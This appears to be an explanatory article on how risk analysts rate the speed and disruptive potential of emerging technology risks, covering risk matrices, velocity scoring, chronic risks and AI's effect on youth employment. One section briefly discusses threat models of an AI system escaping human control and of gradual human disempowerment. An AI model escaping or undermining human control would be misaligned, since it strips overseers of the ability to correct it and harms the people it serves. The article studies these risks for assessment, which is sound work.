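# Comparing the speed and disruptive potential of emerging technology risks

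## What an emerging risk is and how risks are usually rated

An emerging risk is a new risk, or a familiar one under new conditions, whose likelihood and size nobody can yet estimate well. Governments, insurers and research institutes keep watch lists of such risks, many of which come from new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), engineered biology and quantum computing. People who compare these risks mostly want to know how soon each could cause harm (its velocity) and how far the technology behind it could displace existing practices, institutions or protections (its disruptive potential). The standard way to rate risks is to score their likelihood and impact. This method works best for hazards with a long record, such as floods, and doesn't directly measure velocity or disruptive potential.

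### Risk, hazard, exposure and driver

Two American consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a definition that risk analysts still use. For them a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario gives a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), made up of a description, a probability and a measure of damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

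R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

An analyst can sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get a curve that shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage. Kaplan and Garrick treat this curve as the risk. They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it reduces the curve to its average. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 20 deaths both come to ten expected deaths, but a health service would prepare for them differently. Strictly, they want a family of curves, since the analyst is also unsure which curve is right.

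Critics of an American reactor safety study had objected that the list of possible scenarios is endless, so every analysis leaves some out. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding an entry for all the scenarios nobody has thought of and giving it a probability too. Analysts always have some evidence about that entry, because they know that nothing in it has happened yet. This is substantial evidence after decades of operation, but little evidence for a technology only a few years old.

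A hazard is a source of danger, and it exists whether or not anyone goes near it. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean poses a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They write this as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, so more safeguards can make a risk small but never zero.

*Understanding disaster risk*, from the United Nations information site PreventionWeb, describes exposure as the people, buildings and other assets in hazard-prone areas. A technology's exposure is its users and whatever depends on it. A driver is an underlying change that raises or lowers a risk. *Underlying disaster risk drivers*, from the UN's disaster office (UNDRR), lists poverty, rapid urbanisation and demographic change as drivers that increase exposure and vulnerability or reduce the capacity to cope. A technology getting better or cheaper is a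 driver in the same sense.

### The likelihood-impact matrix

Few organisations draw a full curve for every risk they face. Many use a grid instead, such as the one in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The register covers 95 risks and linked scenarios. The grid's columns show how likely a scenario is to occur within a set period, and its rows show the scenario's impact. The grid below shows a single entry, a pandemic.

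| Impact | 1: under 0.2% | 2: 0.2–1% | 3: 1–5% | 4: 5–25% | 5: over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Catastrophic | | | | Pandemic | |
| 4: Significant | | | | | |
| 3: Moderate | | | | | |
| 2: Limited | | | | | |
| 1: Minor | | | | | |

To rate the pandemic risk, assessors first define a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the risk that is still plausible. In this scenario, an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. They judge the chance of this happening within five years to be between 5% and 25%, which gives a likelihood score of 4. They then assess impact across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, international order and the environment, and base the score mainly on the most severe consequences. The pandemic scores 5 for impact, which means catastrophic.

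A risk's likelihood rating depends on the period it covers. The UK government uses five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because malicious threats can change much faster. If the yearly chance is constant, 5–25% over five years is roughly 1% to 6% a year, while the same band over two years is about 2.5% to 13% a year. Two risks can therefore be in the same likelihood column even though one is more than twice as likely to occur in any given year. The speed at which a threat changes affects these ratings mainly through the choice of period.

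The scales are also deliberately coarse. Under the method for the 2023 register, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each likelihood column covers probabilities about five times those of the previous column. This lets one chart show both very rare and fairly common events, but a risk can become several times more likely without changing column. Assessors also give each score a confidence rating and draw lines from the plotted point to show their uncertainty. The point itself shows only the reasonable worst case, which is one triplet in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, and the chart omits the rest of the curve.

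*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK approach as semi-quantitative because assessors put numbers on judgements that are partly qualitative. This is a reasonable compromise for contingency planning, but it is harder to defend when the risk being rated is still changing.

### Where the matrix strains

The most obvious problem in rating an emerging risk is the lack of a loss record. An insurer can price house fires from past claims, but nobody has comparable data on advanced AI. Touzet and colleagues list this lack of history among the reasons AI risk is so uncertain. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a body in Lausanne that advises on risk policy, warns in its *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) that focusing on likelihood or impact at an early stage can mislead, because the usual ways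 of projecting frequencies and losses don't work under so much uncertainty. But IRGC concedes that an organisation has to assume some likelihood to filter its list of risks.

Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as the tool to use when data are scarce. They separate frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials, from probability, which is a degree of belief. Suppose someone is about to draw a coupon blindfolded from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have that the number will be 632 or lower, and you can use the same scale for an event that has never happened. This view seems right as far as it goes, since a missing loss record is a reason to give a wide range for the likelihood rather than leave it blank.

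A likelihood based on past events is less useful when the hazard itself changes. A river will be much the same in five years, apart from the effects of climate change. But the UK government notes that AI can automate the launching of cyber attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lowers the barrier to entry. A likelihood based on last year's attackers is then out of date, so the assessor has to forecast how the technology will change before forecasting the harm.

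Exposure also changes as more people adopt the technology. Suppose each user of a new system has the same small yearly chance of causing a serious accident, and the number of users doubles every year. If the first year's users count as 1, the five-year total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 user-years. An assessor who assumed constant use would have counted 5. The true chance of an accident over the five years, if it is still small, is therefore about six times the estimate. That difference is more than a full column on the UK scale, even though the technology and its safety record haven't changed.

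A long chain of events can be hard to predict even when each step is well understood. IRGC gives the example of a path with five junctions, where the most likely branch at each has a probability of 0.8. The whole path has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the most likely future would still not happen about two times in three.

Some organisations therefore screen emerging risks before they score them. The appendix to the IRGC guidelines describes how the reinsurer Swiss Re first sorts early signals by novelty, uncertainty, expert judgement and public awareness, geography, and time to impact. Swiss Re then looks at potential losses and which parts of the insurance business they would hit, so it considers timing before it estimates the size of the losses. According to IRGC, Swiss Re has found it extremely difficult to show how much loss such a process has avoided.

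### Definitions of emerging risk

IRGC defines emerging risks as new risks, or familiar risks that become apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions. Its guidelines sort them by what makes them hard to judge:

- **New technologies, products or behaviours.** Science has little experience of the possible consequences. IRGC's examples are products and processes in nanotechnology and synthetic biology.
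- **Interacting systems.** The danger lies in how familiar risks connect to one another more than in any single component. IRGC points to energy, transport and communications networks. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal fits the description: a voltage surge cascaded into major outages across both countries.
- **Known risks in changed contexts.** A hazard stays the same while the world around it shifts. Geomagnetic storms have always occurred, but PreventionWeb (2015) notes that they threaten more now that societies depend on vulnerable power and telecommunications networks.

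AI can belong under all of these headings, depending on which of its effects an assessor has in mind.

Whether a risk is "emerging" depends as much on what people know as on the risk itself. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles where someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was safe to reach inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. IRGC makes a related point about organisations, where a risk that one manager handles routinely may be unfamiliar to another. It sees no sharp line between emerging and familiar risks, and expects good information and management to make some emerging risks familiar over time. A risk can also come off the watch list because it fades without ever causing harm.

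The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) offers a list instead of a one-line definition. In ISO's *Risk management* (2023), a technical specification with the number ISO/TS 31050, emerging risks can include:

- risks that an organisation has not recognised or experienced before;
- familiar risks in a context where existing knowledge does not apply;
- risks that are evolving significantly;
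- systemic risks;
- novel combinations of risks.

ISO then describes emerging risks in terms of knowledge, measurement, time and volatility. The knowledge problems include weak signals, which are open to bias, and insufficient data to determine likelihood and consequences. Insufficient data is clearly a measurement problem too. Volatility refers to conditions that can change rapidly or unpredictably, and to unstable data.

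ISO distinguishes how fast an organisation's surroundings change from how fast the risk's own characteristics change. Either can change quickly without the other. A hospital might adopt a diagnostic program across every ward in a year while the program's typical errors stay the same. Fraud against a bank, on the other hand, might change every month even if the bank's business barely changes. "Fast-moving" could describe both situations, but they require very different remedies.

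The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, also defines emerging critical risks by their significance. Its *Framework on management of emerging critical risks* covers risks that cross borders, are highly uncertain and affect whole systems. It sets out seven steps for governments, from early detection to putting recommendations into practice. *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks*, a follow-up study of four countries, restates that an emerging critical risk must be new, or familiar but evolving under new conditions, and must also rank among the most strategically significant because of its likelihood and the national importance of its consequences.

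To decide whether a risk is critical, a government has to estimate the quantities that are hardest to estimate while the risk is emerging. Official bodies can also disagree about how fast a risk is before they score it. The OECD definition covers events with a sudden onset, such as earthquakes, those with a gradual onset, for which it gives pandemics as an example, and steady-state risks such as organised crime. The UK government treats a pandemic as an acute risk that needs an emergency response, and plots it on the same grid as fires and terrorist attacks.

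### Emerging technologies and the risks they carry

An emerging technology is something different from an emerging risk. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, drew a definition from 12 core studies in innovation research, which agreed on surprisingly little. Their definition has five attributes:

| Attribute | Meaning | Core studies that include it |
|---|---|---|
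| Radical novelty | A new basic principle, or an existing technology in a new use | 2 |
| Relatively fast growth | Faster than other technologies in the same domain, in funding, patents, researchers or products | 3 |
| Coherence | A lasting identity of its own, with a community of experts around it | 4 |
| Prominent impact | A considerable effect on one domain or on the whole economy | 9 |
| Uncertainty and ambiguity | The main effects lie ahead, and people disagree about what the technology is for | 7 |

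Technologies are classed as emerging partly because they grow fast and have prominent impact, criteria that are similar to speed and disruptive potential. Calling AI or quantum computing "fast" and "high-impact" therefore adds little to calling it emerging. It is more useful to compare how fast and how disruptive each technology is. But Rotolo and colleagues judge growth against other technologies in the same domain and consider absolute levels rather meaningless, which makes comparison across domains difficult. A laboratory technique might grow very fast by the standards of biology but slowly by those of software.

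The attributes also change over time, and Rotolo and colleagues sketch them as S-shaped curves. Early on, novelty and uncertainty are high while growth and impact are low. Then growth takes off, the community settles and novelty starts to fade. This means there is least growth to measure when early warning would be most useful. An existing technology can also become novel again when people find a new use for it. Wireless communication began as a laboratory method for measuring electromagnetic waves, and it became radically novel again when people used it to communicate with lighthouses, to broadcast speech and later to carry data.

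A technology is a source of risk rather than a risk itself, although a survey may list "AI" beside "flooding". Touzet and colleagues apply this distinction to the capability tests that AI developers publish. They write that a model's capabilities are sources of risk and that a test score is an input to a risk estimate. The estimate also needs a path from the capability to some harm, with a likelihood and a severity. For example, it might specify who could misuse the model, against whom, and past which defences.

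One technology can have many such paths. An OECD expert group on the future of AI reviewed about 250 sources, found 36 potential risks and settled on ten priorities, including more sophisticated cyber attacks, manipulation of information, accidents in critical systems, concentration of power in a few companies or countries, and greater inequality. A cyber attack can stop a hospital's work within hours, whereas inequality builds up over years. A single velocity score for "AI" would have to average these speeds and would describe none of the risks well.

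The UK government accounts for AI in several parts of its risk planning. It treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, a long-running challenge that gradually harms the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it separately from the matrix. It also requires the officials responsible for each acute risk to show how AI and other chronic risks could make that emergency worse. The science and technology department keeps an AI risk register which, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page, includes scenarios where people lose control of an AI system.

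## Telling a fast-moving risk from a slow trend

Risk assessors have several ways of separating urgent risks from slow ones. The UK government divides risks into acute and chronic, the reinsurer Swiss Re divides them into structural and emerging, and the UN's disaster office distinguishes sudden-onset from slow-onset disasters. AI and several other risks count as urgent under some of these schemes and slow under others. Assessors can avoid much of this confusion by asking separately how fast the driver behind a risk is changing and how fast the harm arrives.

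### Three ways to sort risks by speed

The UK government lists acute risks in its National Risk Register. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), published in July, covers 26 chronic, or long-running, risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. A risk is acute if it needs an emergency response. Acute risks usually develop quickly, but a drought can build up for months and still end in an emergency.

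Swiss Re's *SONAR* (2025), an annual report on new risks for insurers, distinguishes structural risks from emerging ones. Structural risks come from fundamental trends and already affect insurance markets. The report sorts emerging risks into short-term and medium-term bands.

| Category | Risks in the 2025 edition | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Distrust of insurers, excess deaths, digital technology, liability claims that outgrow economic causes, ageing | Lawsuits over AI failures |
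| Emerging, short-term | Extreme heat, deepfakes and disinformation, fungi, new healthcare technology, drones | Faked evidence for claims, errors in AI-assisted care |
| Emerging, medium-term | Plastics, workforce and skill shortages, ultra-processed foods | Changes in the skills that jobs require |

Swiss Re's time bands mostly reflect when insurance claims are likely to arrive, which can be long after the damage starts. AI appears in all three bands because its effects reach insurers at different times. Plastic pollution is decades old, but plastics are in the medium-term band because Swiss Re is watching for a new wave of lawsuits as scientists link plastic particles to illness.

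Extreme heat shows how unstable these labels are. Swiss Re put it in the short-term band in June 2025, although in the detailed entry the company expects long-term impacts to mount as the climate warms. *'Chronic' Heat Risk in Europe Draws Warning From Swiss Re Unit* (Naik, 2026) reported on a warning from Swiss Re's research arm in August 2026, during Europe's fifth heatwave of the year. Both "short-term" and "chronic" are defensible, since heatwaves already cause losses and will keep getting worse.

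The UN's terms come closest to describing how fast the harm itself develops. UNDRR's *Definition* of a disaster says that a slow-onset disaster emerges gradually, and gives drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as examples. A sudden-onset disaster follows a hazardous event that emerges "quickly or unexpectedly", such as an earthquake, a chemical explosion or the failure of critical infrastructure. The "or" is a flaw, because it means a slow leak could count as sudden if nobody was monitoring it.

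The Platform on Disaster Displacement notes that slow-onset disasters leave more time to plan evacuations, while sudden ones often require urgent aid. But people don't always use the extra time. When conditions worsen only slightly each week, there is no obvious moment to act. Famines take months to develop, yet about a quarter of a million people died in Somalia's famine of 2011.

Some disaster researchers reject the distinction, arguing that all disasters are slow. An earthquake lasts seconds, but the weak buildings that kill people may have gone up over decades. This seems right about causes, but the distinction still matters for emergency response, because rescue teams need to know how many hours they have.

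### How the UK assesses chronic risks

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed a new method for the *Chronic Risks Analysis* because they judged that scoring probability and impact works less well for systemic, enduring risks. A likelihood-impact matrix needs an event that either happens or doesn't within a set period, whereas ageing is already under way. Its likelihood is therefore 100% over any period, and the damage depends on how far it goes and what else is happening at the time.

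The team chose the 26 risks by consulting officials and outside experts. For each assessment, they gathered published evidence and had academics and government departments challenge it. They then explored how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or, where none existed, running workshops. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. A typical entry therefore contains a description, some possible futures and a diagram of links, but no score.

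The government also wants organisations to combine risks and trace the consequences over 20 years or more. An example in its guidance combines three chronic risks. AI helps criminals design ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Firms try to hire more people to defend their systems, but a skills shortage leaves many understaffed and open to attack. A matrix that scored ransomware and the skills shortage separately would not show how one makes the other worse.

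Nobody can rank the results of this method. A minister can't tell from the analysis whether AI deserves more money than plant pests, which have an entry in the same format.

The AI entry describes rapid advances that "pose enduring challenges", including progress that outpaces safety measures. The technology changes fast, with the computing power used to train AI models doubling every three to four months according to the entry, but the need to manage it has no foreseeable end. On this reading, "chronic" refers to how long the problem lasts, and it is reasonable to classify AI that way, although the word is easy to mistake for "slow". The entry's diagram also links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

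End-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, is an even clearer case. The government lists it among the chronic risks but calls it "rapidly evolving" in a footnote. The government has held back its analysis of the risk while it reviews the short- and long-term impacts.

The timetable is a more serious weakness. The government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could mean 2029. That interval suits ageing but is too long for AI. The 2025 entry's examples of complex tasks AI can perform, passing exams and creating images from text prompts, already looked dated by late 2026.

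### Separating the driver from the harm

A driver changes fast if an assessment of it soon goes out of date. Harm arrives fast if the speed of onset, the time from a triggering event to the first serious harm, is short. The two can vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Harm arrives fast | Harm arrives slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver changes fast** | AI-assisted cyber attack | Job loss from AI |
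| **Driver changes slowly** | Extreme weather made worse by climate change | Ageing |

Estimates of the likelihood of AI-assisted cyber attacks can go out of date with each new model. An attack can do serious harm within hours, so defences have to be in place before it begins.

The trend behind extreme weather is slow, but a single heatwave can kill within days. According to Swiss Re, the average heatwave in major American cities now lasts four days, about one day longer than in the 1960s, and forecasters can follow a change that gradual. Swiss Re also cites a 2021 "heat dome" in Oregon associated with at least 69 deaths. Fire can be even faster. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) reports that the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles helped set a new record for insured wildfire losses. When a slow trend produces fast events, an estimate of their likelihood stays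 useful for years, even though the emergency services may have only hours to respond.

Ageing is slow in both respects. Someone who retires at 65 today can expect a retirement about 16% longer than someone who retired in 2000, and the UN forecasts that the share of people over 65 in rich countries will rise until the mid-2040s. The costs build up gradually in pensions and healthcare, and can become enormous without ever causing a sudden disaster.

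Job loss from AI is the hardest case to classify as either a fast-moving risk or a slow trend. The technology changes within months, but an employer may respond by recruiting less and waiting for people to leave, in which case any effect on employment appears late in the statistics and is mixed up with other causes. AI can also fit both labels at once. In a central bank speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the speaker lists AI with climate change and ageing as "ongoing structural changes" that affect long-term growth, then adds that it is already affecting financial stability because financial firms use it so widely.

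A fast driver with a slow harm also creates a measurement problem. Suppose a driver doubles every *d* years and its effects take *L* years to show up in the data. By the time the effects appear, the driver has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a doubling time of one year and a lag of three years, that factor is 2³ = 8, so the data reflect a much weaker technology than the one now in use. The true harm isn't necessarily eight times the measured harm, because harm may not grow in proportion to the driver. A lag matters less for ageing. If the length of retirement grows by 16% in 25 years, a ten-year-old figure will be only about 6% too low. An assessor can therefore wait for good data on ageing, but waiting as long for data on AI could be risky.

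### Antimicrobial resistance and tipping points

Antimicrobial resistance can be slow or fast, depending on whether it is assessed for a country, a patient or a hospital. Every use of an antibiotic favours the microbes that survive it, so resistance tends to spread through a country over years, and the extra deaths build up gradually. At that scale both the driver and the harm look slow, and the UK government classes the risk as chronic. For a single patient, both can be fast, because resistance can sometimes evolve during one course of treatment and a resistant bloodstream infection may kill within days. In a hospital, the driver can be slow and the harm fast, as when resistance rises for years before an outbreak fills a ward in a week.

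The scheme can still work here if assessors state whose harm they are timing, but they often don't. Swiss Re applies its short-term label to a closely related problem, the spread of fungicide-resistant fungi, because it is thinking of future insurance claims. Its interest in drug resistance goes back to a 2015 article on antibiotics, so a risk can remain "emerging" for a decade.

Tipping points are a more serious challenge. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes state, often abruptly and sometimes permanently. Fertiliser can wash into a shallow lake for years while the water stays clear. Then algae take over within a season, and cutting the fertiliser back to its earlier level may not clear the water again. An assessor who measured only the fertiliser would see a slow, steady trend until the collapse. Like extreme weather, the lake has a slow driver and a fast harm,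 but it gives less warning because the early damage is so small.

Ice sheets pose the opposite problem. Warming could push an ice sheet past the point where people can stop it shrinking, but the sea would then rise over centuries. The UN lists sea-level rise as an example of a slow-onset harm, yet the last chance to prevent it might pass long before the worst flooding. For some risks, people have to act long before they would be hurt, so assessors need to estimate both the speed of onset and the deadline for acting.

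### AI and young workers

Employment among young people is the best available test of whether AI is advancing quickly but causing harm slowly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and tracks employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

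Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6%, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

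The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and little of it comes from dismissals or resignations. This helps explain why the harm is so hard to see, since a graduate who never gets an offer doesn't appear in any count of redundancies.

It is much less clear that AI is the cause. Critics disputed the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and it shrinks when they control for the education levels of different occupations. Education might be a rival explanation, or it might be how AI has its effect, because language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach.

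Other details do point to AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, so expensive borrowing is not an obvious explanation. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their own work.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the US and the UK. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according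 to a November 2026 article by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Given the Canadian result, something besides AI must be holding back hiring in the less exposed jobs, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline. But a general slump in youth hiring wouldn't by itself explain why exposed occupations did so much worse in the American data. AI probably accounts for part of that gap, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

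AI's effect on employment may still grow. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, calls the net effect on jobs "still uncertain" because the record is short and firms' adoption of AI remains modest. Genre and Parpais report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees said they were using generative AI at the start of 2026, but mainly in support functions. The firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the following three years.

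### Could an AI catastrophe build up gradually?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the sudden catastrophe people often picture, such as a system escaping control or helping someone to release a weapon. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure systems and economic disruption interact and weaken society's ability to recover. A shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse. As with the lake, the harm accumulates slowly up to a threshold, and the end may still be abrupt.

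*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a final shock. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, competition pushes each institution to use it. People then have less bargaining power, and institutions have less reason to look after them.

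The UK government's AI entry mentions the first step of such a process, that automation could reduce income tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens to democracy when a state can fund itself without its citizens' work. They also argue that the losses reinforce each other. For example, voters might try to correct the economy through politics, but whoever controls the AI-run economy could already have more political influence than the voters. This could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seeking power.

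The best objection is that slow harm leaves time to correct it. People would notice they were losing income and influence while they still had votes, courts and property, and they could use AI to help understand the problem and coordinate a response. The objection has some historical support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that in earlier waves of innovation, the generality of human abilities kept people employed and raised real wages.

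Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the objection treats people's power to respond as fixed, when that power is what is being lost. The disagreement then depends on whether people recognise the problem before they lose the means to fix it. The employment data give only limited support to either side. Total employment is still growing, so there is little sign that the process has gone far. But more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, researchers with millions of payroll records still can't say how much of a 19% gap is due to AI. It would therefore be unwise to assume that people will recognise a gradual loss of influence in time.

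Current safety testing focuses more on sudden catastrophes than on gradual ones. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Chin includes sudden loss of control because it is one of the risks that motivate the capability tests leading AI developers typically run, and gradual loss of control because people increasingly regard it as credible. Testing one model's abilities is a sensible way to look for a system that could escape control, but it would reveal little about harm caused by thousands of institutions each replacing people with models that work as intended.

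## Risk velocity, how it is scored, and response time

Some organisations score a risk's velocity, or how quickly it turns into harm, alongside its likelihood and impact. The scores are hard to compare because people use "velocity" for several different intervals. The common formulas also give velocity different weights, so they can rank the same two risks differently. Velocity is easier to act on when assessors compare it with response time, the time needed to notice a risk, decide what to do and put a working safeguard in place.

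### What "velocity" can mean

People use "velocity" to mean at least four different intervals. The table shows how they differ in a made-up case where an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory.

| Interval | In the laboratory example |
|---|---|
| Time until the triggering event | Years until an escape, if one ever happens |
| Speed of onset | Days from the escape to the first serious illness |
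| Speed of spread | Cases double every three days |
| Time until someone notices the harm | Weeks until doctors recognise a new disease |

A hospital near the laboratory mostly needs to know the speed of onset. A national health service also needs to know how fast the virus spreads and how long it would go unnoticed. If cases double every three days, one case will have grown to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if doctors recognise the disease after 30 days, but to 2⁵ = 32 if they recognise it after 15. The speed of onset is the same either way, so a score based on it alone would not reflect this 32-fold difference.

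The time until the triggering event overlaps with likelihood. If the chance of an escape is a constant 10% a year, the average wait is ten years. An assessor who scores both the likelihood and the wait therefore counts much the same information twice. The other intervals begin at or after the trigger, so they add new information.

### How the idea entered risk management

*Risk and control velocity* (Parkin, 2022), a master's research report on workplace safety from New Zealand, traces the term "risk velocity" to a 2009 insurance trade publication. Parkin found no agreed definition in the literature since then. A 2010 definition covered the onset of a risk, its impact on the business and the speed of the business's reaction, so some writers treated response as part of velocity from early on.

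COSO, a group of American accounting and finance associations, commissioned *Risk Assessment in Practice* from two Deloitte consultants, Curtis and Carey (2012). Curtis and Carey define speed of onset, or velocity, as the time between an event and when the company first feels its effects. They recommend scoring it because unlikely events often happen "with astonishing speed", which likelihood and impact scores don't capture. Their scale has five levels, while Parkin's has eight.

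| Time | Curtis and Carey's score | Parkin's label |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, or nearly so | 5 | Extremely fast |
| Days to weeks | 4 | Very fast |
| Months | 3 or 2 | Fast or medium fast |
| 1–5 years | 1 | Medium slow |
| 5–15 years | 1 | Slow |
| 15–50 years | 1 | Very slow |
| Over 50 years | 1 | Extremely slow |

Curtis and Carey's scale suits a company that plans a year or two ahead. It is less useful to a government, because a harm that takes 18 months and one that takes 60 years both score 1. Parkin started with six levels and found them inadequate for old books containing arsenic, a hazard that can exist for many years before it harms anyone.

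The top of Curtis and Carey's scale also mixes up two intervals, the warning before an event and the delay between the event and its effects. A score of 5 means that there is "little or no warning" and that the effects are instantaneous, but some risks don't fit both conditions neatly. A hurricane gives days of warning and then does much of its damage at once. A thief who copies a company's customer records may give no warning, yet the company might not feel the effects for months.

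Curtis and Carey rank risks by likelihood and impact, then adjust the ranking for speed of onset and other considerations, without putting velocity into a formula. On their charts, a bigger dot means a faster risk. In their example of a company with 60 risks, the arrival of substitute products and a breach of American anti-bribery law score almost the same when likelihood is multiplied by impact (16.2 and 16.0), but the substitutes have the lowest speed score and the breach has the highest. Their dots are therefore close together but very different in size, so a director can see at once which risk would leave less time to react.

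Parkin divides velocity into more parts. Time to cause runs from when someone identifies a risk until a threat is close enough to set it off. Time to impact is how long the risk takes to produce the accident. Time to outcome runs from the accident to each of its consequences, and time to recover is how long it takes to get back to normal.

One of Parkin's examples is a manufacturer that replaced its three-pedal forklifts with a two-pedal model. About a year later, a driver braking suddenly reacted as if driving the old model and pressed the wrong pedal. The forklift skidded about eight metres into another, but nobody was hurt. Parkin rates the time to cause as medium fast, the impact and outcome as extremely fast, and the recovery, which took about a month of repairs, as very fast. A single velocity score for this accident would hide the year in which the company could have noticed the problem.

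Time to cause starts when someone identifies the risk, so a company that notices a danger late will rate it as faster than one that noticed it early. A fixed starting point, such as the date a technology goes into use, would avoid this.

Parkin also introduces "control velocity", which is how long a safeguard lasts before it fails and is easily confused with the speed of a response. Process piping, for instance, may corrode over years or rupture in an instant. The idea comes from reliability engineering, but it is also useful for emerging technologies because a safeguard can become obsolete without breaking. Parkin applies these definitions to four case studies, including a volcanic eruption and a wildfire, but does not test them in the field. There is little evidence yet that scoring these intervals leads to better decisions.

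### Two formulas and a reversal

Many organisations want a single number for each risk. Two formulas for including velocity are common:

(likelihood × impact) + velocity

(likelihood + velocity) × impact

Suppose every score runs from 1 to 5. Risk A is unlikely but extremely damaging, and arrives fairly fast. Risk B is likely, moderately damaging and slow.

| | Likelihood (L) | Impact (I) | Velocity (V) | L × I | (L × I) + V | (L + V) × I |
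|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| Risk B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 15 |

Without velocity, risk B scores higher than risk A, 12 to 10. Adding velocity to the final score ties the same two risks at 13, while adding it to likelihood instead puts A ahead, 25 to 15.

The results differ because the formulas give velocity different weights. When velocity is added after likelihood and impact are multiplied, it contributes at most 5 points, while the product can reach 25. When velocity is added to likelihood before multiplying by impact, each point of velocity adds as many points as the impact score, which is five for A and three for B. This is partly reasonable, since speed matters more when the damage is great. But the formula also treats one step of velocity as exactly equal to one step of likelihood, for no obvious reason.

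Scores like these are ordinal, meaning they rank risks without showing how far apart they are. On Curtis and Carey's sample scale, a likelihood of 4 means once in 2 to 25 years, and a 2 means once in 50 to 100 years. Risk B could therefore happen anywhere from 2 to 50 times as often as risk A, but multiplying the scores treats it as exactly twice as likely.

NC State's *Survey of Risk Assessment Practices* (2015) lists other ways to combine scores, including adding likelihood and impact. Adding gives A and B 7 points each, so B no longer ranks above A, even before velocity is considered. Addition can be the better method. If each step up a scale means a fivefold increase, as on the UK government's likelihood scale, the scores behave like logarithms, so adding them corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. This is exact only if each step of impact also means five times as much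 damage.

### Cox's critique and the usual defence

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued against this kind of scoring in general, partly because a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks. Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity*, for example, rates any annual loss of $10 million or more as a high financial impact, so a loss of $10 million gets the same rating as a loss of $500 million.

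Cox also showed that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and damage from 0 to 1, and rates a risk as low if both are under 0.5 and as medium if only one is. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and damage of 0.35 is rated low, and its expected damage is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and damage of 0.05 is rated medium, although its expected damage is only 0.035.

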